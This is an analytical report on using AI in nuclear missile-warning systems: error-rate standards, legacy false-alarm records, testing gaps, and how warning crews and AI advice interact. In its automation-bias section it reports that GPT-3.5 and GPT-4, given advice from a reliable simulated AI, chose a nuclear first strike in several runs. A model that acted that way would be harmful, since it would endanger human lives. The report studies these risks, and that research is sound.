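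Saltini and Pan's partial answer is that when a configuration exceeds the ceiling, its owners must either remove the riskiest uses of AI or strengthen the safeguards. In this example, removing the AI would bring back the worse system, so the owners should strengthen the safeguards. Whether they would do so or leave things as they were depends on whether the limit requires them to improve the old system.

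A stricter proposal makes the problem worse. An article published by the European Leadership Network, a think tank, calls for a moratorium on neural networks, the kind of machine learning behind most recent AI, in critical nuclear command systems until the technology is fully explainable. This condition would apply whatever the software's error rate. Saltini (2025) writes in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* that no current technique makes a large, complex model interpretable without some loss of performance. A government that insisted on full explanation could therefore end up with a detector that made more mistakes. It might accept the extra mistakes if it thought unexplained ones were harder to catch, but it should first estimate how many there would be.

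### Do people ask too much of machines?

People often hold machines to a higher standard than they hold each other. Some want to wait for nearly perfect driverless cars, for example, and people lose trust more quickly in an algorithm than in a person after a mistake. If an absolute limit on error only expressed this reaction, a defender of the relative standard could fairly call it a bias that leads to deaths.

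One way to test the demand is to imagine that the crew and the software were known to have the same true error rates in every condition they would meet. It would then be hard to justify preferring the crew on grounds of safety, because the victims of an accidental war would be no better off if a human had caused it. Saltini and Pan take this view, saying that the safety outcome is what matters.

In reality nobody has that knowledge, and the uncertainty is usually greater for a new model. A programmer can in principle trace how conventional software got from its input to its output, but Lin points out that the numbers inside an advanced machine-learning system do not translate into rules a person can follow. Testers therefore have less reason to expect a good score on past events to carry over to new ones. People can also look beyond the sensor data, as officers had to do in November 1979.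 These are reasons to demand a larger margin or more testing before trusting a model's measured error rate, but not to set a different ceiling for machines. The extra margin should shrink as evidence accumulates.

Another of Lin's reasons for keeping people in the decision is that wisdom, compassion and mercy have a role in it. This matters for whether to launch, but much less for whether a bright spot in an infrared image is a missile or a wildfire.

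### What American law requires

Congress has not set a numerical limit on error in the provisions that deal most directly with the subject. The closest is Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, reproduced as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies. Congress said there that AI could strengthen early warning networks, but that particular care was needed so that it did not increase the risk to the country's most critical strategic assets. It also made it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The wording about not increasing risk resembles a relative standard, but it concerns the compromise of strategic assets and does not mention false warnings.

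The act for fiscal 2026 may lead to something more specific. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1533 orders the Pentagon to form a team on AI assessment, which is to write a department-wide framework that includes performance standards and testing procedures. The report's summary of the section mentions no numerical limit. The Federation of American Scientists' overview of the nuclear provisions, *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, lists nothing on AI or on errors in warning. Senators had wanted to speed up an AI platform for detecting threats and giving early warning, but GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* reports that the final act left out the provision.

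Congress is willing to put numbers in nuclear law. The same act permanently requires the Air Force to deploy at least 400 intercontinental missiles.

Military requirements for nuclear command and control are mostly expressed as adjectives. An excerpt from the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists them as "assured, timely, secure, survivable, and enduring". Numerical requirements may exist out of public view. The 2011 instruction required strategic warning to meet separate technical standards and listed ten measures of effectiveness for theatre warning, which the government blacked out before release. A secret limit could still guide engineers, but nobody outside the government could tell whether it was strict enough or whether a new system had met it.

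### A ceiling with no regression

The two standards can be combined. Saltini and Pan pair their ceiling with a broader goal, that AI in nuclear command and control should not increase the risk of nuclear weapon use. Saltini's 2025 brief states both standards without a number, in the requirement that an AI failure must not lead to miscalculation or increase the risk of a catastrophic outcome.

Under a combined standard, a new system has to stay below the ceiling and do no worse than the system it replaces. In these invented cases, the ceiling is 1 in 10 million a year.

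| Case | Legacy risk per year | New risk per year | No worse than legacy? | Below the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | Yes | No |
| B | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | No | Yes |
| C | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20 million | Yes | Yes |

Only case C passes. The fixed limit prevents a poor legacy system from setting the safety standard, and the comparison with the legacy system prevents a government from replacing a good system with a worse one that is still within the limit. The fixed limit also stops gradual decline. If each successor to the new system in case C were allowed to be 10% worse than the last, the eighth would exceed the limit.

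The rule against regression can cover missed attacks as well as accidental launches. A country that lowered its launch risk by making its detectors less sensitive could stay under the ceiling but would fail a requirement to miss no more missiles than before.

Case A remains awkward because the new system is ten times safer than the old one but still fails the combined standard. A government could handle this with a temporary approval, using the better system at once and committing to add enough safeguards for the whole chain to meet the ceiling by a set date. The deadline would have to be enforceable, or the temporary approval would become the relative standard in practice. To know which case they were in, officials would also need an estimate of how often the legacy system goes wrong.

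## What is known about the error rates of legacy systems

The relative and combined standards both require the present system's error rate. Nobody outside government has that figure for the American system now in service. The closest public data are yearly counts that stop in 1983.

To be usable as a baseline, a figure needs five things behind it:

- A defined error. The tester has to say whether the figure covers false tracks, false reports or conferences, and which launches the system ought to have reported.
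- A count of those errors.
- A denominator, meaning the number of chances the system had to make the error. Ten false reports from 1,000 fires and glints is a poor record, and ten from a million may be a good one. For missed detections the denominator is the number of real launches.
- Known truth. Someone has to know what flew from a source other than the system under test, because a missile that no sensor detects leaves nothing to count.
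- An unchanged system. The sensors, software and procedures behind the figure have to be the ones that the new system would replace.

### The conferences of 1977 to 1983

The yearly counts are NORAD's tally of its own telephone conferences, which Marsh (1985) published in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences to evaluate possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
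|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

NORAD counted the conferences it held, and researchers disagreed about which of them were false alarms. Marsh counted a false alarm only when the system reported a launch and wrongly labelled it a threat, and the NORAD commander called a threat assessment conference before anyone had confirmed it. By that definition, there were six false alarms in seven years. Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey, whose work she criticised, counted every conference to evaluate a possible threat as a false alarm, which gives 999. False alarms rose sixfold over the period by their definition, but stopped after 1980 by hers.

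Neither number measures how well the software distinguished missiles from other things. Marsh attributed the rising middle column to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and a change in the Joint Chiefs' criteria for convening a conference. Of these, only the sensors' sensitivity concerns the detector. Officers also went through the conference procedure for test launches they expected from intelligence, so some of the 999 followed a correct detection.

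False alarm rates can be calculated only per calendar year. Marsh divided six false alarms by six years to get one a year, although her table covers seven. All six occurred between 1978 and 1980. If they had occurred at random over the seven years, the chance of all six falling within some three-year span would have been about 3%, so the system had probably changed. Marsh wrote that procedures had changed, and that by 1985 the commander would probably look for a fault before calling a threat assessment conference if the sensor site could not confirm a launch.

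It is also unclear what happened in the six events. Marsh wrote that in every case the sensor site had no indication of a launch. That conflicts with accounts of two conferences from the same years, one prompted by a radar's false launch report in October 1979 and the other by real Soviet missiles in March 1980.

The table has no column for missed detections, although Marsh discussed them and how they trade off against false alarms.

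She used the series to estimate the risk of accidental war anyway. She assumed that the United States would retaliate only if satellites and radars gave false alarms at the same time. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a launch order takes at least three, so the second false alarm would have to start within 27 minutes of the first. If false alarms arrive at random at a rate of λ a year, double false alarms occur at a rate of about λ² × 27/525,600 a year, where 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. At one false alarm a year, a double false alarm would occur about once in 19,500 years. At two a year, the rate from 1978 to 1980, it would occur about once in 4,900 years.

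Marsh considered her figure cautious because it also counted pairs of false alarms on the same kind of sensor. But the formula assumes that false alarms are independent, and six conferences are far too few to show how often a single fault affects both kinds of sensor data.

### What Strategic Command keeps to itself

Hayes reprinted Marsh's table in July 2026 and found no current public data equivalent to it. Nobody outside the government can tell how many events the system detects and dismisses each day.

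Hayes gives examples of what the 2011 instruction's ten blacked-out measures of theatre warning might cover, including the time from the sensor's detection to the user's receipt of the report, the time needed to get a second kind of sensor on the target, and the warning time left before impact. All of his examples concern speed. The ten measures may well include error rates too, but if his examples are representative, Strategic Command could have graded its theatre system without measuring how often it was wrong.

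Records that could support a baseline probably exist. Each cancelled false report should have left one, and the instruction also required units to explain known mistypings in a daily situation report. An official with access to these records could count both kinds of error. Misses would be harder to count because there would be no report to cancel.

Two other measures in the instruction relate indirectly to misses. Strategic Command rated its infrared and radar coverage green, the top rating, if the sensors covered at least 75% of the threat area, so up to a quarter of the area could be out of view. For theatre warning, SBIRS calculated the weakest signal it could detect in each region, and from that the smallest missile it should detect there. Both measures are estimates of what the sensors should detect, so they can't replace the record of actual detections that a baseline requires.

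### Five real events a month, or several hundred

For recent years, the only public information is scattered remarks by officials. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), a press article about a machine-learning filter for false tracks, gives Space Force figures of 6,500 potential events a month and 1,200 false alarms for each real event. Together, these imply about five real events a month.

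Hayes gives a range of six to 20 missiles in an uneventful "cold shift" at Buckley, which he took from a November 2025 YouTube video. He doesn't give the length of a shift, but two shifts a day would mean 360 to 1,200 missiles a month, at least 65 times the other figure. Two earlier statements give figures in between.

| Source | What was counted | Real launches a month |
|---|---|---|
| Sodders, 2023 | "Real events", implied by the ratio | About 5 |
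| Air Force colonel, around 2016 | Missile events | Over 25 |
| Squadron commander Davenport, for 2020 | Missiles | About 83 |
| Hayes, 2026 | Missiles in quiet shifts, at two shifts a day | 360 to 1,200 |

Counting a salvo as one event could explain only part of the gap, because the average event would have to contain more than 60 missiles to close it, and a quiet shift presumably has no large salvos.

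More launches in recent years could explain another part. In the BBC's *Sparring in space*, Colonel Ann Hughes of the Space Force said her unit had been exceptionally busy because of the wars in Europe and the Middle East. But the war in Ukraine was already in its second year when the Space Force published its ratio, so an increase in launches alone is unlikely to explain a factor of 65.

The gap could come from different definitions of a real event. The 2011 instruction's definition of a missile event included surface-to-air missiles, space launches and objects falling back from orbit, as well as ballistic missiles. A crew that counted all of these would get a much higher number than an office that counted only the ballistic missiles it had to report.

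The two parts of the Space Force's statement could also refer to different stages of processing. Sodders switches between "events", "tracks" and "false alarms", and never says that the 1,200 false alarms are among the 6,500 events. The ratio may cover every track the software forms, while the 6,500 events are only those that reach the crew. In that case, 360 real launches a month would come with about 430,000 false tracks, and the software would discard nearly all of them before anyone looked.

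According to the article, the filter is meant to cut the false events "presented to operators", which suggests that the ratio describes what crews see. This makes it more likely that the Space Force and Hayes's source counted different kinds of launch, although only the Space Force could confirm it.

The Space Force's figures and Hayes's have very different implications for anyone testing a replacement. Taken at face value, the Space Force's figures imply that one event in 1,200 is real. Hayes's imply between one in 18 and one in five, with 6,500 events reaching the crew. To show a miss rate below one in 100, a tester needs about 300 launches, all detected. Collecting that many would take four and a half years at five launches a month, but less than four weeks at 360 a month.

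### Why nobody has a miss rate for nuclear attack

No country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so the American system's miss rate for such attacks can't be calculated from its operating record, however long that record is.

Miss rates have to be estimated from other launches. In fiscal 2014, DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, recorded that the Air Force used its infrared satellites to observe domestic and foreign launches, and that the satellites also took part in missile defence flight tests. The American tests are the most useful for a baseline because the tester knows exactly when and where each missile flew. Foreign launches are more numerous but less reliable as evidence. If every sensor misses one and no government announces it, the miss goes unrecorded, so a miss rate based on foreign launches will tend to be too low. A missed missile is more likely to be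 discovered in a theatre war, because people may notice the impact.

A test launch is also easier to detect than an attack would be, because crews sometimes know from intelligence to expect it and nobody is trying to blind the satellites. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, notes that satellites in geosynchronous orbit, which stay above the same part of the Earth, may be particularly vulnerable to attack because they are few and their positions are predictable.

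GAO also reports that current warning satellites cannot easily detect, identify or track the hypersonic missiles that rival countries are developing. These missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound, stay mostly within the atmosphere and can manoeuvre. Even a near-perfect record on ballistic missiles would not carry over to them. Legacy systems probably miss the newest weapons most often, and those weapons also have the fewest past launches from which to measure a miss rate.

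### What the Pentagon's testers found

DOT&E's annual reports to Congress contain the best-informed public judgements of SBIRS. They include a good deal of information about how the Air Force tested the system, but almost none about how often it erred.

The earliest relevant source, *Space-Based Infrared System, High Component (SBIRS HIGH)*, from the report for fiscal 2005, gives only a relative finding, that the first stage of SBIRS continued to perform better than the legacy system. "Legacy system" then meant the older Defense Support Program, but the term now refers to SBIRS.

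In autumn 2012 the Air Force ran a two-week test of the ground system with the first dedicated SBIRS satellite. DOT&E reported that the system detected and reported every missile event, real and simulated, in that test and in earlier testing that summer. It didn't publish the number of events or the false report rate. A perfect score on 30 events is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 10%, and on 300 events, up to about 1%. A perfect detection score also means little without a false report rate. The DOT&E follow-up a year later repeated the finding, again without numbers. By then the Air Force had held a further trial and accepted the system, and Strategic Command had certified it for strategic warning.

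The 2016 test came closer to a measured baseline. For 11 weeks the Air Force ran new ground software, Block 10, in parallel with the old ground system, which stayed in operation. The testers used real launches, simulated sensor data and playbacks of recorded events, according to DOT&E. Comparing the two outputs would have shown where one system erred and the other didn't, but the public summary contains only cybersecurity findings.

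A later version of the software, Block 20, was meant to detect dimmer targets by suppressing more background clutter. After its test in 2019, DOT&E wrote that it had performed well, "although it failed to meet the thresholds for some operational measures". SBIRS therefore has fixed limits for at least some measures, but the public doesn't know what they are or which ones the software failed to meet. The failed thresholds may have concerned speed or accuracy of location, with no bearing on false reports or missed detections. The Air Force still accepted Block 20 for operations on 29 August 2019, the day after its test centre issued a classified report.

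In 2019 the Air Force also could not emulate some emerging threats to SBIRS, and DOT&E warned that this would hamper its assessment of how the system would perform against realistic threats. In that year's report, according to SpaceNews, DOT&E wrote that the Pentagon had "no real means to assess adequately" how its space systems would perform in a representative environment. In its report for fiscal 2025, DOT&E still listed space and missile defence among the areas where the Pentagon lacked test capability, and added that safety, security, cost and logistics limit live testing.

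The next generation may get less independent testing. Pentagon leaders have cut DOT&E's staff, and GAO found that the cuts had eliminated two of DOT&E's directorates, one of which covered space, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The Pentagon has also removed links to DOT&E's annual reports from its website, citing operational security. The files were still on the site when POGO, a watchdog group, checked in August, and POGO has posted its own copies.

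### A baseline that keeps moving

Even if fully declassified, these test results would describe a system that no longer exists. The tests of 2012, 2016 and 2019 all included Defense Support Program satellites, the first of which was launched in 1970, and the Space Force has now retired the last two. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reported on 1 October that they took part in an exercise in early September 2026 and then moved to a graveyard orbit. Fewer viewpoints could change both error rates, because the software has fewer chances to check one satellite's detection against another's.

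The software has changed as well. On 23 September 2025 the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley accepted the second delivery of a new ground system called FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), which included new software for processing the satellites' data. Space Operations Command announced that it would work faster and with more accuracy, but gave no figures and did not explain whether "accuracy" meant fewer false tracks, fewer misses or a better estimate of where a missile would land. The squadron was the first unit in the command to use FORGE, so "the legacy system" may have meant different software in different units, at least for a time.

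FORGE's designers intend to update it continually, and it will have to handle data from very different satellites. GAO lists four successors to SBIRS with more sensitive sensors, 24 to 36 satellites in medium orbit, and hundreds in low orbit. The Space Development Agency, which is building the low-orbit group, plans to order a new batch every two years and replace each satellite after about five. Collecting a baseline over four and a half years would take nearly as long as each low-orbit satellite is meant to last.

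Evaluators can measure the old software at the time of the comparison by running it on the same recorded data as its replacement. In 2016 the Air Force already had the main things this requires, two ground systems running in parallel and a stock of recorded events. A new test of this kind would give a current error rate for the tracking software, provided that someone could establish what each recorded event was. It would not give a rate for false reports, because the warning crew decides which tracks to release.

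## What is known about the judgement of warning crews

A warning crew's errors are harder to measure than the software's, because no crew ever works without software.

Warning software filters the signals and links them into tracks before an operator sees anything. Crews can sometimes check one display against another, as officers did during the circuit fault of June 1980, but machines produce both displays. Any measure of human performance in missile warning is therefore a measure of people using particular software at a particular threshold, and the same people might do better or worse with different software or a different threshold.

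Researchers who study people and AI usually test the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Missile warning can't be tested with the person alone, because nobody can see a launch on another continent unaided. A tester can instead compare the crew using the old software, the crew using the new software, and the new software releasing reports by itself.

A crew can misjudge a track it sees by releasing a false one, which its pass-through rate measures, or by rejecting a real one. Its dismissal rate is the share of real missile tracks that it rejects. Neither rate is public for any real crew, so arguments about crews' judgement rest on a few famous incidents, the absence of an accidental nuclear war, and experiments on people who have never worked in a warning centre.

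### The night of 26 September 1983

The best-known evidence for human judgement comes from the Soviet Union. In September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, an engineer, was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the ground station near Moscow for the Soviet Oko early-warning satellites. The satellites looked for the infrared light of rocket exhaust, as the American ones do. Relations with the United States were bad even by Cold War standards, and earlier that month a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

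The system indicated that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and then that four more were following. Protocol required Petrov to pass the warning up the chain of command. According to Chatham House, he doubted it because the United States seemed unlikely to start a war with only five missiles and because he knew that the warning system was new and little tested. He waited for other evidence of an attack, and none came. He reported a false alarm.

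He was right. The satellite system had registered sunlight on high-altitude clouds as rocket exhaust. His superiors reprimanded him for not following protocol. The public heard nothing about the incident until the 1990s, when Colonel General Yuri Votintsev, the former commander of the Soviet missile defence units, described it in his memoirs.

Petrov's decision shows that a person can catch an error that the software cannot. Both of his reasons came from outside the satellite data. Better analysis of the infrared signal might have identified the sunlight, but he could not have learned from it how an American attack would probably begin or how far to trust a new system.

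Petrov's one correct judgement is very weak evidence of how often an officer in his position would be right. An officer who was right only one time in 20 would still have a 5% chance of being right on the first try, so one success rules out only success rates below 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. Even that assumes the case was picked at random, but people know about Petrov because he was right and because a general later wrote about him.

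The case also tests only whether an officer will reject a false alarm, not whether he would miss a real attack. An officer who disbelieved every warning of nuclear attack would have made the same decision that night and been right ever since, because no such attack has come. Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles would have given him equal reason to doubt a real launch of five, for instance by a rogue commander. He also controlled no weapons. If he had passed the warning on, his superiors would have had to decide how to respond, and nobody can know what they would have done.

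In a second Cold War-style scare, in January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Its path included a corridor that runs from American missile silos to Moscow, and Russian nuclear forces went on high alert for about eight minutes before standing down. The detection was correct, so a better track filter would have made no difference. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, draws on both episodes to argue that a warning does not settle what an event means, and that leaders need time to reassess. Petrov had to judge whether anything had been launched, while the Russians in 1995 had to judge why a rocket had been launched, and a crew might be good at one of these judgements and poor at the other.

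### Decades without an accidental nuclear war

Warning machines have repeatedly produced false warnings, but no country has launched a nuclear weapon because of one. This record suggests that the people in the warning system are reliable, but does not prove it.

The record covers many years but includes few tests of crews' judgement. A quiet year provides no evidence of how a crew would handle a convincing false attack, and only a handful of such events are public. If there had been ten, and people had caught all ten, the failure rate could still be as high as 26% by the formula used earlier for accident-free years.

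The absence of an accidental war doesn't measure the judgement of warning crews alone, because later safeguards also help prevent one. Crews could pass on false warnings fairly often without starting a war, since every later safeguard would have to fail as well. In the American cases of 1979 and 1980, the problem reached a threat assessment conference before officers resolved it.

A selection effect also skews the historical record. If an accidental nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it as a failure.

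An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are 200 possible histories, with careful warning staff in 100 and careless staff in the other 100. Accidental nuclear war kills everyone in one of the careful histories and in 50 of the careless ones. That leaves 149 histories with someone to study them, and the record in all 149 shows no accidental nuclear war.

One historian might argue that a clean record is no evidence about the staff, because anyone able to check it would have found it clean. Another might reply that 99 of the 149 surviving histories have careful staff, which raises the odds that the staff were careful from even to about two to one. Philosophers disagree about which historian is reasoning correctly. Even on the second view, the evidence is weak, because careless staff avoid disaster half the time.

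The selection effect is probably only partial, since many people would likely survive a nuclear war and some would find out how it started. It hardly affects the record of small errors, because a false theatre report may send soldiers to a bunker for no reason, but they survive to record it. Records of cancelled theatre reports, if the Space Force still has them, would be much better evidence about crews' judgement than the absence of a nuclear war.

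### "Beating the system 100% of the time"

*Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, a Space Force article on DVIDS, the American military's media service, profiles a junior member of a mobile missile warning unit. It credits her with consistently outperforming "a key automated weapon system task, beating the system 100% of the time", and with improving the speed and accuracy of missile event reporting.

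If that is a measured result, it would be the kind of evidence a tester needs. But the article doesn't name the task or include how many times she did it, who scored the attempts, or whether they involved real launches or exercises. It also doesn't define "beating" the system, and an operator could be faster than the machine without being more accurate.

A profile of one successful operator is also hard to interpret without the other operators' results. Suppose 20 operators each compete with the machine five times, with an even chance of winning each time. There is a 47% chance that at least one of them will win all five. A unit that profiled its most successful operator could then report a perfect score, even though its operators were no better than the machine on average.

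The profile may be more informative where it makes no comparison with the machine. Sharks spotted a major fault in the weapon system, reported it, and wrote an interim procedure so that crews could keep working during the repair. A test that replays old tracks and counts correct answers would not measure any of this.

### How a better filter can lead to more false reports

The number of false reports depends on both the software and the crew. If the software sends *F* false tracks and the crew passes a fraction *r* of them, the crew will issue *F* × *r* false reports on average. In an invented example, the old software sends 1,200 false tracks for each real event, the ratio in the Space Force's published figures. An AI filter cuts that to 240, but the crew trusts the AI more and checks its tracks less carefully.

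| Software | False tracks per real event | Crew's pass-through rate | False reports per real event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1,200 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.12 |
| AI | 240 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.24 |

The AI removes 80% of the false tracks, but the system as a whole performs worse because the number of false reports doubles. The crew issued about one false report for every eight real events with the old software and now issues one for every four.

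The AI can be an improvement even if the crew becomes less careful. Since the AI sends the crew a fifth as many false tracks, the pass-through rate could rise fivefold, to 1 in 2,000, before the old system would be better. A tester who knows what share of false tracks a filter removes can calculate this break-even rate in advance and then judge whether the crew is likely to stay below it.

The pass-through rate might also rise when the crew is just as careful as before. Suppose that 1,190 of the 1,200 false tracks are obviously false and the crew never releases them, while the other ten look like missiles and the crew releases each with a probability of 1.2%. That gives the same 0.12 false reports. If a filter then removes 960 of the obvious ones, the crew still issues 0.12 false reports, but from only 240 tracks. Its pass-through rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000 with no change in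 its judgement.

A higher pass-through rate after an upgrade may arise because the filter removed only the easy cases, so it does not prove that the crew has become complacent. If the rate rose to 1 in 1,000 in this example, half would come from the filter and half from the crew. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to show crews the same tracks with and without the AI's judgement.

The rate could also fall, because a crew with 240 tracks to look at has more time for each than a crew with 1,200. Whether the extra time outweighs the extra trust depends on how crews behave, and the only public evidence on that comes from experiments.

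### Do people follow a machine that is wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when the machine is more reliable than the person it advises.

Military crews have both trusted automated systems that were wrong and rejected one that was right. In 2003 American Patriot air defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft, although human operators were in the loop. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two of these accidents, which killed three people. The Patriot's automated tracking and identification had failed, and the crews' established practice was to rely on the automated settings. In 1988 the crew of the American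 warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*). Like Petrov's success, these accidents are poor evidence of how often crews judge correctly.

The experiment closest to Petrov's situation comes from an undergraduate thesis that Tao summarises in *AI-nuclear integration*. Tao presented 113 people with five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, participants saw 25 warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

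Some participants had no AI. The others also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI, though Tao had written the outputs in advance. In the first four crises, the AI was reliable for one of these groups and made one obvious mistake for the other. In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly calm, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a strike.

Of the people whose AI had always been reliable, 31.4% launched a strike, compared with 9.1% of those who had seen the AI fail and 8.8% of those without an AI. Tao concludes that a simulated failure during training can protect people from automation bias.

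The percentages fit groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, so the result seems to rest on only about 11 strikes in the first group and three and four in the others. Most participants had no relevant expertise. No group received the same assessment from a human adviser, and Tao acknowledges that people might have deferred to a human expert just as readily.

The training result does not show that participants learned to check the AI, because Tao tested them only on a crisis in which the AI was wrong. Participants who had learned to ignore the AI completely would have done just as well. To distinguish checking from ignoring, the experiment would also have needed a crisis with a real attack that the AI detected and the participants might have missed.

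Tao suggests reasons why the bias could be larger or smaller in real life. Officials might be more careful with real weapons and more reluctant to use them. But they would also be under more stress, and they might have had months or years of good experience with the system, rather than four imaginary crises. Participants could also see all 25 indicators that the AI supposedly used, while real software might combine thousands of signals, too many for any operator to check in time.

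Replacing the human reviewer with a second AI would not necessarily solve the problem. Tao ran the same experiment ten times in each condition on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now well out of date. Without the AI's advice, neither model launched a strike in the final crisis. With advice from the reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four.

### Nine thousand civilians and 236 cadets

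Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with seven or ten seconds to look and part of the aircraft hidden. An AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The adviser was described as extensively tested in some rounds and still in training in others.

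People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after advice from the AI 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a little more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

These percentages include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they are not rates of automation bias. Many participants also had good reason to take advice, because they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing between two options. A trained warning crew should be better at its task and have less reason to defer to a machine. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how trust varies between people than of how much trust to expect at Buckley.

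In the 2026 follow-up, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could work out the right answer, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of rounds and the civilians in 9.0%. When the researchers counted only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences between the groups, the figures were 8.3% and 18.2%.

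The cadets therefore seem to have resisted bad advice better. The difference remained after an adjustment for skill, which was needed because the cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right and the civilians only 52%. The study cannot show whether military training was the cause, because the researchers tested the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar.

Both groups also rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, about 44% of rounds for the cadets and 45% for the civilians. That rate would be alarming in a warning crew, but it is probably inflated, because the cadets' total seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with them. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The total, 516 rounds, is about the number of all easier rounds in which an AI advised the cadets (236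 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%, or about 520).

The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when it was described as still in training. Kahn and colleagues treat this as well-judged trust, but the descriptions carried no information in the experiment because the advice was right or wrong at random under either one. In a warning centre, such trust would help only if the software's test results predicted its performance in service.

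Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. This supports the assumption in the invented example above that better software can raise the crew's pass-through rate, but it doesn't show that the rise would be tenfold, or even that it would exceed the break-even point.

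None of these experiments tested for failure to act when the machine gives no warning, which is the error that would matter if a filter wrongly discarded a missile. Kahn and colleagues say their design could not test for it.

### Is the combination better than the software alone?

Research on people working with AI gives some reason to doubt that human review can only help, though official documents often present it that way. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, which produces text, images and similar content, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. The figures below are average differences, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is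 medium.

| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| Combination against the better of people and AI | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

AI usually helped people, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The second row for the 2026 review comes from only 171 results because few of its papers tested the AI by itself. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

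The 2024 review found that the effect of combining people with AI depended on which did better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination was worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. On bird photographs, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people alone scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

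For missile warning, this means that crew review should help if crews sort tracks better than the software does, and may reduce accuracy somewhat if they sort them worse. Nobody outside the government knows which is true. The averages also come from tasks in which every mistake counts about the same. A crew that is slightly worse than the software on ordinary glints and fires could still be worth having for the rare night when sunlight on clouds looks like an attack. That night would barely affect an average over thousands of routine tracks.

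The Defense Innovation Unit wants alerts to come with confidence scores, but in the 2024 review neither confidence scores nor explanations significantly affected performance. The 2026 review found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations, although that analysis was exploratory and a different feature of the same experiments could be responsible. It also found better results when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. In a warning centre, the software might filter out obvious fires and glare while the crew concentrated on doubtful tracks and on whether the whole picture made sense.

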